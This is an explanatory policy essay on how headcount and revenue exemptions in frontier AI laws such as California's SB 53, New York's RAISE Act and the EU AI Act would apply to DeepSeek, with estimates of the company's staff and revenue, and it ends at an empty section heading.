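# DeepSeek as a test case for size-based exemptions from frontier AI rules

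## Size-based exemptions and the case of DeepSeek

A size-based exemption frees a company from some or all legal duties because the company, or its spending on a product, is small. Labour law contains many such exemptions. Since 2024, American state legislators have also written them into bills on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Those bills deal with catastrophic risk, which California's lawmakers define as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

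DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer with a small staff and low reported training costs, has become the standard example used to argue against size-based exemptions. In January 2025 it released a model close to the best American ones and let anyone download it. Five months later, an expert group convened by California's governor cited the company as a reason to distrust exemptions for small developers.

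### Why laws exempt small firms

Small firms are usually exempted because of the cost of compliance. Part of that cost is fixed. A firm of thirty people needs a written safety plan and someone to handle incident reports just as a firm of thirty thousand does, so the same duty is a greater burden for the smaller firm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that duties should be proportionate to risk, and that the organisations subject to them should have the resources to comply without giving up on innovation. One of its examples is the US Fair Labor Standards Act, under which businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue fall below the "enterprise coverage" threshold and are exempt from record-keeping duties.

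The other common reason for size-based exemptions is to preserve competition. If only rich companies can afford to comply, a safety law protects them from challengers. This worry has some force in AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its analysis of California's SB 53 that high development costs already leave a small number of large technology companies dominant.

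Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, added a third consideration in a letter of support that the committee reprinted. It wrote that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The first claim is a forecast, and it had a reasonable basis. According to the committee's analysis, progress in AI has come mostly from scaling, which means using more and more resources for training, so frontier models are generally the ones that take the most computing power to train. Computing power costs money, so on this view a firm without much money should not be able to build a dangerous model.

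Catastrophic risk makes the exemption contentious because the link between size and harm is weaker than in most regulated trades. An employer with ten workers can injure at most ten of them, so excusing it from keeping an injury log can do only limited harm. A small team's AI model, however, can be copied for almost nothing and serve millions of people. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters, then run and modify it without the developer's help or knowledge. If a model can give expert help in making a pathogen, the number of victims does not depend on how many people the developer employs. Size may still help predict who can build such a model, and a defence of the exemption has to rest on that prediction.

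### Four families of threshold

A legislature that exempts small firms has to define "small", and it normally does so with a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and places heavier duties on whoever exceeds that value. They sort the possible quantities into four families and illustrate each with an example from an area of law unrelated to AI.

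| Family | What the rule would measure in AI | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Employees or revenue of the company | US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping injury and illness logs |
| Cost-level | Money, data, energy or computing power that went into the model | US clean-air rules require permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, depending on the type of plant |
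| Model-level | Results on tests, such as finding software vulnerabilities | US product-safety law limits lead in accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million |
| Impact-level | Users or commercial customers | The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU |

The clean-air example fits only loosely, because emissions are a plant's output and training cost is a developer's input. The distinction behind the table is still sound. Developer-level tests describe the company, while the other three describe what a model took to build, what it can do, and how far it has spread. Two laws presented as exempting small developers can therefore define "small" quite differently.

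The four families also differ in when they can be measured. A company can calculate its headcount and revenue at any time, and it can estimate computing power before training begins because it needs the figure for its budget. Test results are available only once the model exists, and user numbers only once it is public. By then it is too late to require, say, careful handling of the training data.

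Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether a rule covers a developer. Independent evaluators can repeat a risk test, but verifying the computing power used to train a model may require monitoring the facilities where the developer trained it. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York, under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered and non-compliance was widespread.

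They generally advise choosing the quantity that fits the law's purpose. A legislature can sensibly use headcount or revenue to shelter start-ups, but to prevent misuse of a dangerous capability it would do better to use test results for that capability. A catastrophic-risk law that exempts small firms has both aims, and a threshold that serves one may defeat the other.

### The laws

Five measures set specific numbers that DeepSeek can be compared against. Several count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, expressed in FLOP (floating-point operations).

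- California's SB 1047 (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
- California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models above 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with revenues above $500 million.
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, requires safety frameworks and, in the version that the legislature passed in 2025, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours.
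- Illinois's SB 315 is that state's measure on frontier AI.
- The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk by default above 10^25 operations, and gives the regulator room to consider other criteria.

SB 53 places some duties on frontier developers whatever their revenue, although people often describe it as a law that leaves small developers alone. It has two tiers. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short transparency report for each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state and respect protections for whistleblowers. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates (companies under common control), had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these companies must also write, publish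 and follow a full framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments during 2025 raised the revenue threshold from $100 million.

A company therefore has no duties unless its models are above the compute line, however high its revenue. If they are, it has some duties even when its revenue is below the revenue line.

The European law has a different kind of flexibility, called designation, which lets the regulator bring a named model under the rules by decision. Annex XIII allows the regulator to weigh a model's parameter count, data, training cost, test results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a model that the numerical thresholds miss.

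### DeepSeek from V3 to V4.1

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade, set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and paid for its research. Liang Wenfeng, one of the fund's founders, runs DeepSeek. The fund's backing explains how a company with little business of its own could afford large numbers of chips. The link between the two companies also matters under any law that adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's.

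DeepSeek released the two models behind its rise less than a month apart. Its *Change Log* (2026) dates the general-purpose model V3 to 26 December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 to 20 January 2025. R1 works through a long series of intermediate steps before answering, a method that OpenAI had brought to market only in September 2024 with o1. DeepSeek published R1's weights and offered the model in a free app.

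Within a week the app topped Apple's US download chart. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, lost close to $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock-market history. Investors had assumed that building a frontier model required American-scale spending, and that US export controls on advanced chips would hold Chinese firms back. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million, which cast doubt on both assumptions, although the figure excluded staff, experiments and hardware purchases.

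When DeepSeek unveiled its next flagship model, Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026) still introduced it as the company that had rattled Silicon Valley.

The main releases since V3 are these:

| Date | Release | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | General-purpose model |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | Reasoning model |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | First DeepSeek model to combine reasoning with the use of tools |
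| 24 April 2026 | V4-Pro and V4-Flash (preview) | 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion active; 284 billion parameters, 13 billion active |
| 13 August 2026 | V4-Pro (full release) | Stronger at agent tasks, in which a model carries out a job over many steps |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | 552 billion parameters; 8 billion active for input, 16 billion for output |
| 17 October 2026 | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Update of V4.1-Flash |

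These models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters, the "active" ones, process each token (a word or piece of a word). The computing power needed depends on the active parameters, so a model with a huge total number of parameters can take fairly little computing power to train and run.

Sources differ somewhat on how close these models came to the frontier. DeepSeek (2025) claimed that V3.2 performed at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek (2026) claimed that V4-Pro rivalled the world's top closed models, but conceded that it trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in world knowledge. The software developer Willison (2026) was slightly more reserved in *DeepSeek V4*, calling V4 "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price". He also noted the MIT licence, which lets others use and alter the models with very few conditions.

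V4.1-Flash came next. DeepSeek (2026) described it as the smallest member of a new family, reported that it beat V4-Pro on its benchmarks, and said a V4.1-Pro would follow. No V4.1-Pro appears in DeepSeek's log up to 13 November 2026. The latest model there is the October update, which the company called minor, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*.

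Any statement that DeepSeek is small needs a date, because the company has changed since it shocked the markets. By the end of October 2026, it had raised about 100 billion yuan in its latest funding round, ahead of a planned stock-market listing, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026).

### The argument of the California Report

Newsom commissioned the California Report after he vetoed SB 1047, and its final version appeared on 17 June 2025. In its section on thresholds, Bommasani and colleagues argue that many small entities can develop hugely influential and potentially risky models, "as demonstrated by the Chinese company DeepSeek". They conclude that thresholds based on properties of the developer "may inadvertently ignore key players". They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by conventional measures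 such as headcount. They add that a test of company size may catch an enormous firm in another industry that is only trying out AI.

The wording is more careful than later quotations suggest. Bommasani and colleagues object to "generic" and "customary" measures that ignore how the AI industry works, which leaves room for a better-designed developer-level test. They also don't want compute to be the only test; at most they would use it as a first filter. But the passage gives no headcount, revenue or training cost for DeepSeek, and one Chinese company is weak support for a claim about "many small entities".

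Critics of SB 1047 made a related argument before DeepSeek was widely known outside the field. In May 2024 SIIA (2024), a software industry association writing as part of a coalition against the bill, objected that smaller models can present much greater risks than large ones. In September, Newsom's veto message warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as those the bill covered, or more so. Both were talking about small models, however, and DeepSeek is a poor example of those. Willison thought V4-Pro was the largest open-weight model at its release. DeepSeek may instead show that a small company, or a cheap training run, can produce a large and capable model.

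Trade groups soon conflated the two ideas. In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet quoted the DeepSeek passage to argue against SB 53, in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. They wrote that the bill should focus on the risk of the model and not the size of the developer, and that by leaving out companies with revenues under $500 million it failed to address "small but malicious models". They did not mention the lighter duties that such companies would still have, and they assumed that revenue was what would have excluded DeepSeek. Still, an argument is not wrong because a bill's opponents use it, and Anthropic's forecast that small companies are unlikely to build powerful models needs an answer.

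The argument contains three claims that require different evidence: that DeepSeek was small, that a size test would have excluded it, and that the exclusion would have mattered.

Whether DeepSeek was small depends on the measure and the date. Even in the same month, its classification can differ depending on whether we measure employees, revenue or training cost, and including High-Flyer may change it again. If DeepSeek was small only by a measure that leaves out most of its resources, it is weak evidence about what small firms can do.

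A firm can be much smaller than Google and still exceed the size threshold in a law. When a law sets several conditions, the one that excludes a developer may also have nothing to do with the firm's size. If DeepSeek's models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, SB 53 would not have covered them even without its $500 million revenue threshold.

Exempting DeepSeek would have mattered only if its models were capable of serious harm and the legal duties could have changed what the company did about it. The second condition depends partly on whether American and European law reaches a company in Hangzhou, because a transparency requirement that did not bind DeepSeek would not have changed much. Even if a size test missed DeepSeek because it was small, the omission may have done no harm.

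## Exemptions by number of employees

Headcount is the most familiar way to define a small business. A law that uses it has to specify whom to count, over what period, and whether to include the staff of connected companies.

### How a headcount test works

The AI Act relies on the European Commission's general definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), from a 2003 recommendation. The definition counts staff in annual work units. A person who works full-time for a whole year counts as one unit, and part-time and seasonal workers count as fractions. The total includes employees, owner-managers and partners who work regularly in the business, but not apprentices or, normally, independent contractors and the staff of outside suppliers. An AI developer that employs the people who label its training data will therefore look larger than a rival that buys the same work from another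 company.

The SME test takes its headcount from the latest approved annual accounts, so it uses a yearly average that may be well over a year old. A company that grows past the limit keeps its SME status until it has exceeded the limit for two accounting years in a row. The American workplace-safety exemption for businesses with at most 10 employees is stricter, since an employer loses it if it had more than 10 employees at any time in the previous calendar year. The choice of rule matters a great deal for AI companies, which can double in size within a year.

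The Commission also adds the staff of connected companies. If one company controls another, usually through a majority of the votes, the two are "linked" and their entire workforces count together. A stake of 25% to 50% normally makes them "partners", and a proportionate share of the staff counts. Without this rule, a large group could put its AI work in a subsidiary with fifty employees and claim the exemption.

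### DeepSeek's staff in 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek does not disclose how many employees it has, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Argentine outlet Perfil as *DeepSeek planea duplicar el tamaño de todos sus departamentos tras nueva financiación*. After R1's release, sources told the Financial Times that DeepSeek had about 160 employees, compared with roughly 2,000 at OpenAI in December 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek 'clearly not interested' in scaling up*. Other press reports put DeepSeek's 2025 headcount at under 200.

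DeepSeek's technical papers offer a rough check on its number of employees because they credit a large share of the people involved. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, counted 197 authors on the V3 paper. DeepSeek listed 148 under research and engineering, 30 under data annotation and 17 under business and compliance, with two people in more than one group. The R1 paper had 194 contributors, and 223 people appeared on at least one of the five papers DeepSeek published between January 2024 and February 2025.

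These lists have more names than the reported payroll of 160, which suggests treating 160 as the low end. It could still be correct, since an author list can include interns, outside collaborators and people who have left. On either count, DeepSeek had fewer than 250 people when it released R1.

By the spring of 2026 this was no longer clear. The V4 report credited nearly 300 people in research and engineering, about twice as many as V3 had, although TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) noted that 10 contributors had left. A Hoover Institution update counted 356 authors across seven papers, but that total is cumulative, so it is a poor guide to how many worked there at any one time.

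DeepSeek announced on 25 June 2026 that it planned to at least double the staff of every department, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026). The notice covered only 33 positions, some for building data centres in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. In September, the head of a single team advertised about 150 openings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026). At the end of November the company was still recruiting for AI agents for office work, chip design and security, among other things, as Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek扩大AI代理团队招聘 加速布局自动化办公* reported.

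DeepSeek may not have filled all the jobs it advertised, so its current size can only be estimated. If it has doubled its staff as planned, it plausibly has between 400 and 600 employees. Doubling a staff of 200 gives 400, and doubling the V4 research list, less the known departures, gives about 580.

### DeepSeek under the EU definitions

In May 2025 the Commission added a category above the SME, the small mid-cap, for companies that have outgrown SME status but are still far from large. The limits are now these:

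| Category | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microenterprise | Under 10 | Up to €2 million | Up to €2 million |
| Small enterprise | Under 50 | Up to €10 million | Up to €10 million |
| Medium-sized enterprise | Under 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | Under 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |

To be an SME, a company has to be below the staff limit and within one of the two financial limits, but it may exceed the other financial limit by any amount. A developer below the staff limit can therefore be an SME with billions in the bank, as long as its sales are small. This can apply to an AI laboratory funded by investors.

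Counted on its own, DeepSeek was within the staff limit for a medium-sized enterprise in January 2025. Its status at that date would probably have depended on its accounts for 2023, the year it was founded, when it was likely even smaller. If its turnover was also below €50 million, it was an SME.

Counting the staff of the hedge fund High-Flyer could change whether DeepSeek is exempt. If DeepSeek has 160 employees, High-Flyer would need only 90 to bring the total to 250. If DeepSeek has 197, High-Flyer would need 53. An established trading firm could easily employ that many.

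Whether DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's employees are counted together depends on who owns the two companies. If High-Flyer held a majority of DeepSeek, the companies were linked and the Commission would count all their employees. If Liang Wenfeng personally controlled each company, they were linked only if they operated in the same market or in adjacent ones, meaning directly upstream or downstream of each other. A hedge fund and a model developer don't obviously meet that condition, even though High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's research. DeepSeek was therefore small by its own headcount, but it is uncertain whether it was still small as part of Liang's group.

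The outside investors of 2026 matter less to DeepSeek's employee count. Perfil reported that Tencent, a state-backed AI fund and others were to invest about 30 billion yuan at a valuation of around 350 billion. Their combined stake would be less than a tenth of the company, well below the 25% at which an investor's employees start to count toward the total.

DeepSeek has probably grown past 250 employees, but the two-year rule delays any loss of SME status. If its average staff first exceeds the limit in 2026, it could remain an SME until it closes its accounts for 2027. After that, it might still be a small mid-cap, even with the 100 billion yuan it has raised, if its turnover stays below €150 million.

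### What small status brings a model developer

SME status gives developers of general-purpose models few benefits. The guide for small firms at artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the Future of Life Institute, lists several concessions in the AI Act: free access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products), lower assessment fees, simpler documentation forms and dedicated help lines. Most of these concern AI systems built for particular uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. Priority access to the sandboxes also requires an office or branch in the EU.

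The Act has a looser principle for developers of general-purpose models, that duties should be proportionate to the type of provider. The voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, puts this principle into effect. An early draft had separate performance indicators for SMEs. The final version, from July 2025, gives SMEs and small mid-caps simplified ways to comply, and they may be excused from some reporting commitments.

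Neither the Act nor the Code exempts small developers from the core duties for models with systemic risk. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Whether DeepSeek had these duties depended on its models, chiefly on the computing power used to train them, and not on its headcount. The duties began only in August 2025, so they did not yet bind anyone when R1 came out.

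In the text adopted in 2024, the Act's lower cap on fines for SMEs does not extend to model developers. For most offences the Act caps a fine at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for SMEs the lower figure applies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. That concession is in Article 99, which covers banned practices and AI systems. Model developers fall under Article 101, where the cap is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, regardless of the firm's size. For a developer with a turnover of €10 million, the concession would have lowered the cap from €15 million to €300,000. The Commission must still keep any fine proportionate, but this does not guarantee a small developer a lower fine.

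### Why headcount is a poor guide to capability

Europe's caution about headcount is sensible, because the number of people at an AI company is a poor guide to what its models can do. AI companies use computing power for much of the work that would take extra staff in other industries. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek had put more than $500 million into its technology by the time of R1, which is more than $3 million for each of its 160 employees.

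OpenAI had about twelve times as many employees as DeepSeek, yet Zegart and Johnston counted only 265 authors on the system card (the safety documentation) for o1, the model that DeepSeek wanted R1 to match. R1's paper listed 194. Companies credit people differently, so the two lists are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the groups behind the two models were similar in size. Most of OpenAI's other employees presumably worked on other research, or on selling and supporting its products. Under a headcount test, those employees would have counted as evidence of greater capability.

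Even within DeepSeek, a small group seems to have mattered most. The company named 18 of R1's 194 contributors as core contributors, and 31 researchers worked on all five early papers. Zegart and Johnston found that these 31 had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for the o1 authors, and took this as a sign of experience. The citation figures need some caution because the database behind them lists a few DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital and a drug company, apparently by confusing people with the same name. The author counts come from the papers themselves, so they don't have this problem.

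In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Guido Appenzeller, a partner at the venture-capital firm, describes the same pattern among American start-ups. He describes companies of seven people, most of them with doctorates in computer science, that spend much of their funding on computing power. He adds that a couple of doctoral students can sometimes raise more than $100 million, enough to train a model that some would place near the frontier. a16z invests in such companies and wants lighter rules for them. But if Appenzeller is right about what they can build, an exemption based on number of employees would exempt some of the developers that a catastrophic-risk law is meant to cover.

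Headcount is somewhat related to how ambitious a model is, since DeepSeek credited about twice as many researchers and engineers on V4 as on V3. However, the relation is too loose to base a threshold on. A limit of 250 employees might have covered the company by the time of V4, but it would not have covered V3 or R1.

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by headcount, as Bommasani and colleagues remark, but only in comparison with giants such as Google. UDN's *DeepSeek 大徵才 人力將倍增 補齊邁向商業化各項能力*, a Taiwanese report from June 2026, gave Anthropic 3,000 employees and OpenAI more than 5,000. Both figures are far above the EU's limits, as OpenAI's headcount already was in December 2024. Of the developers in these comparisons, only DeepSeek would have been exempted under an ordinary small-business limit.

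### What headcount does measure

The best case for counting staff is that headcount shows which companies have people to do the paperwork, regardless of capability. Bommasani and colleagues give this reason for such a test. Appenzeller says that nobody in his seven-person companies knows anything about law or policy, and that writing a single impact report would slow them down badly. A revenue test can miss this lack of staff. a16z mentions a company that reached annualised revenue of $500 million in about 15 months with few employees, and so faces the same category of duties in California as Google and Microsoft.

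Headcount measures the staff a company has chosen to employ, which may be far fewer than it could afford, so a wealthy company with few employees can still hire a compliance team. An industry insider quoted by the Financial Times said that DeepSeek's founder was wealthy and kept the company lean on purpose. The company's first paper already listed a compliance team of seven. For V4, DeepSeek (2026) published separate technical documentation covering the model's release, dependencies and architecture. A full plan for managing catastrophic risk would require much more than that, including tests for dangerous capabilities, but a lack of staff would have been a weak excuse for not producing one.

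The paperwork argument therefore supports simplifying forms and reporting for small firms, which is mostly how the EU uses headcount. It does not justify excusing a developer from finding out whether its model is dangerous.

The main American frontier laws do not use headcount, so DeepSeek's 160 employees would not have exempted it from any of them. California's two bills set their limits in computing power and dollars, and New York's bill, as a16z described it in 2025, relied on training cost. The DeepSeek example is a sound objection to exempting companies by number of employees, but neither California bill did that.

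## Exemptions by revenue

California, New York and Illinois all place the heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so whether DeepSeek counts as large under these laws depends on its revenue.

### How California's test works

SB 53 counts gross revenue, meaning a company's income before costs. This makes sense because many AI developers lose money, and a test based on profit could exempt a company with billions in sales. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the enacted text, does not restrict the count to revenue from AI or from California. A carmaker that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would therefore be a large frontier developer because of its car sales.

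The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer's status stays the same from January to December. A developer can work out its duties at the start of the year, which helps with planning, but the test is slow to reflect growth. Suppose a company sells nothing until November 2026 and then takes in $100 million a month. Its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) is $1.2 billion, but its 2026 revenue is only $200 million, so it stays below the threshold throughout 2027.

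For the same reason, the fast-growing start-up in a16z's example would not fall under the same rules as Google and Microsoft as soon as its run rate reached $500 million. It would do so only after a calendar year in which its revenue exceeded that amount, and only if it had trained a model above the compute threshold. *The Frontier Act*, a federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office, would instead apply its test to developers and their affiliates over the preceding 36 months.

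SB 53 adds the revenue of affiliates to the developer's own. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, directly or through intermediaries. The law's list of definitions does not include "control" or "gross revenues", so the meaning of both terms could be disputed in a case like DeepSeek's.

### From $100 million to $500 million

SB 53 had no revenue test until the summer of 2025. The version of 8 July covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, reported that the bill's author had agreed to add a revenue threshold of $100 million, so that the bill would cover only major developers and spare smaller start-ups. The figure came from Anthropic, which had used it that month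 in its proposal for transparency rules.

The committee presented the revenue test as a response to the California Report, which had called compute an imperfect way to decide whom to regulate. But the report had also advised against using the usual measures of company size, citing DeepSeek as its example. The committee's own analysis listed DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models at the time, alongside OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0.

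The threshold had risen to $500 million by the hearing on 11 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase among the changes intended to address opponents' concerns. The same amendments dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee did not explain why $500 million was the right figure.

The September amendments also created the lower tier, which gave some duties to frontier developers below the revenue line. Under the July proposal, those developers would have had none. A frontier developer with revenues of $50 million therefore gained some duties, while one with revenues of $300 million lost most of the duties it would have had.

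In one of the findings at the start of the AGORA text, the legislature concedes that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then require more legislation. In another, it states its aim of not burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". In January 2025, DeepSeek was small by revenue but close to the frontier, so it did not fit that description.

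### What a developer below the line still owes

A developer that passes the compute test but not the revenue test has the duties in the middle column.

| Subject | Frontier developer up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report for each new model | Website, contact channel, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
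| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days; alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same |
| Public statements | No materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | The same, also for claims about the company's own framework |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
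| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | No duty | Write, publish and follow one; review it every year |
| Risks from internal use of models | No duty | Summary to the state, normally every three months |

The basic transparency report does not cover a model's risks. If DeepSeek had filed one for R1, Californians would have learned which languages the model supported and what its licence allowed, but DeepSeek had already published most of that information. The report would not have shown whether the company had tested R1's ability to help someone make a pathogen. Only the summaries in the right-hand column cover such tests.

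Incident reporting could reveal more, but it depends on the developer discovering the incident. A company can watch for misuse of a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot monitor downloaded copies.

The lower tier is also weakly enforced. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to large frontier developers. This is true even for failing to report an incident, although smaller developers have the same reporting duty. The revenue threshold would therefore have determined whether DeepSeek had to assess catastrophic risk publicly and whether it could be fined.

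### The same test in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally relied on training cost. An amendment added the revenue test, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions of an affiliate and a large frontier developer almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* confirms that the compute and revenue thresholds match California's. Under both laws, some duties apply regardless of a developer's revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

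New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but again only for large frontier developers. These companies must also file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a share of the scheme's running costs.

Illinois uses the same $500 million threshold and also counts affiliates, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The main difference is timing. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need a safety framework or an audit until 1 January 2028. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one sent to the governor, the audit duty begins in January 2028 or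 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

Since the three definitions match, a single calculation of DeepSeek's revenue will do for all of them.

### DeepSeek's revenue, year by year

DeepSeek had little to sell before R1, so its revenue for 2024 must have been far below $500 million. At the start of March 2025, the company published usage data for 24 hours in late February, when its models processed 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens. It calculated that this usage would have brought in $562,027 at R1's list prices.

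DeepSeek cautioned that its real income was substantially lower because V3 cost less to use than R1, the website and app were free, and customers paid less at night. Even the theoretical figure comes to about $205 million over a full year, less than half of California's threshold but about twice the $100 million that the Assembly committee proposed in July.

DeepSeek's sales had grown quickly by 2026. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* cited two people with direct knowledge, who said annualized revenue had more than doubled from under $500 million a few months earlier. Part of the increase came from a price rise.

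The exact date in 2026 when the run rate reached $1 billion is less certain. The $7.5 billion fundraising resembles DeepSeek's first round, which closed in late May, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *DeepSeek needs more cash*. But the price rise suggests a somewhat later date, because DeepSeek was still advertising permanently low prices around the time of that round.

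DeepSeek's revenue for 2026 depends on when the jump came. If its run rate averaged $400 million before the jump and stayed at $1 billion afterwards, revenue for the year would be $700 million with a jump at the end of June, or $600 million with one at the end of August. DeepSeek would miss the $500 million line only if the jump came after October. If the average before the jump was only $250 million, the jump would have had to come by the end of August for DeepSeek to reach $500 million. DeepSeek therefore probably passes the revenue test for 2026, but not by a wide margin.

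Because the test uses the preceding year's revenue, DeepSeek would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027 at the earliest, and only if it had also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. By then, R1 will have been public for almost two years. V3.2, V4 and V4.1-Flash will also have been released while DeepSeek was below the revenue threshold.

The delay in covering a new developer comes from the revenue test, not from California's enforcement, since SB 53 did not exist when DeepSeek released R1. A new developer normally releases a strong model before earning money from it, and that revenue counts toward the test only after the calendar year ends. If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot recall copies downloaded in the meantime.

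### Whether High-Flyer would have made DeepSeek large

High-Flyer's revenue could have brought DeepSeek over the threshold earlier. The European rules count companies with the same individual owner together only if they work in the same or adjacent markets, but the American laws have no such condition. If Liang Wenfeng controls both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the fund's revenue counts in full, even though trading shares has little to do with selling access to a language model. It would also count in full if High-Flyer owned DeepSeek.

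Liang's control of DeepSeek is fairly clear. In the 2026 funding round, most investors had to invest through a partnership that he manages, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). They received no voting rights and cannot sell for five years. Only a state-backed fund invested directly and kept its votes. Under this arrangement, Tencent's investment alone does not make it an affiliate. If Tencent controlled DeepSeek, Tencent's own sales would take the developer far past $500 million.

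Liang founded High-Flyer with partners, and a regulator would have to establish that he controls the fund as well. The rest of this calculation assumes that he does.

High-Flyer's revenue consists mainly of fees. The trading gains belong to its clients, so they should not count as the manager's revenue, although a law that leaves "gross revenues" undefined does not settle the point. A hedge fund typically charges a yearly percentage of the assets it manages and keeps a share of the gains. With fees of 1% of assets and 20% of gains, the formula is:

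revenue = assets × (1% + 20% × annual return)

Press reports put High-Flyer's assets at about $8 billion when R1 came out. At that size, its funds would have needed to gain about 26% in 2024 for fees to reach $500 million. A 10% gain would have brought in only $240 million in fees. DeepSeek would therefore probably not have counted as large under the affiliate rule in January 2025.

Press reports in January 2026 put the average return of High-Flyer's funds in 2025 at about 57%. At that return, the formula gives fees of about $740 million even on $6 billion of assets. The real figure may be lower, because many funds charge performance fees only on gains above an earlier peak or a market index. But DeepSeek's own sales also count toward the total. If they came to $100 million, High-Flyer would have needed only $400 million to bring the total to $500 million.

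| Year of duties | Revenue that counts | DeepSeek alone | With High-Flyer, if Liang controls both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (R1, V3.2) | 2024 | Far below the line | Probably below |
| 2026 (V4, V4.1-Flash) | 2025 | Below | Plausibly above |
| 2027 | 2026 | Probably above | Very probably above |

The affiliate rule could have classified DeepSeek as large about a year earlier, in time for V4 but still too late for R1. A threshold of $100 million might have covered R1 too. If that test had counted affiliates, a gain of just over 1% on $8 billion would have put High-Flyer above the threshold. For a company in DeepSeek's position, the September increase in the threshold may therefore have mattered more than the decision to use revenue.

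All this depends on records of ownership and fee income that an American regulator would have to obtain from China. The New York State Senate text partly addresses this by requiring large frontier developers that are privately held to name everyone who owns 5% or more of them. But a developer that considers itself small does not have to disclose its owners, so the state may never learn that an affiliate's revenue would make it large.

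### Why revenue understates DeepSeek's reach

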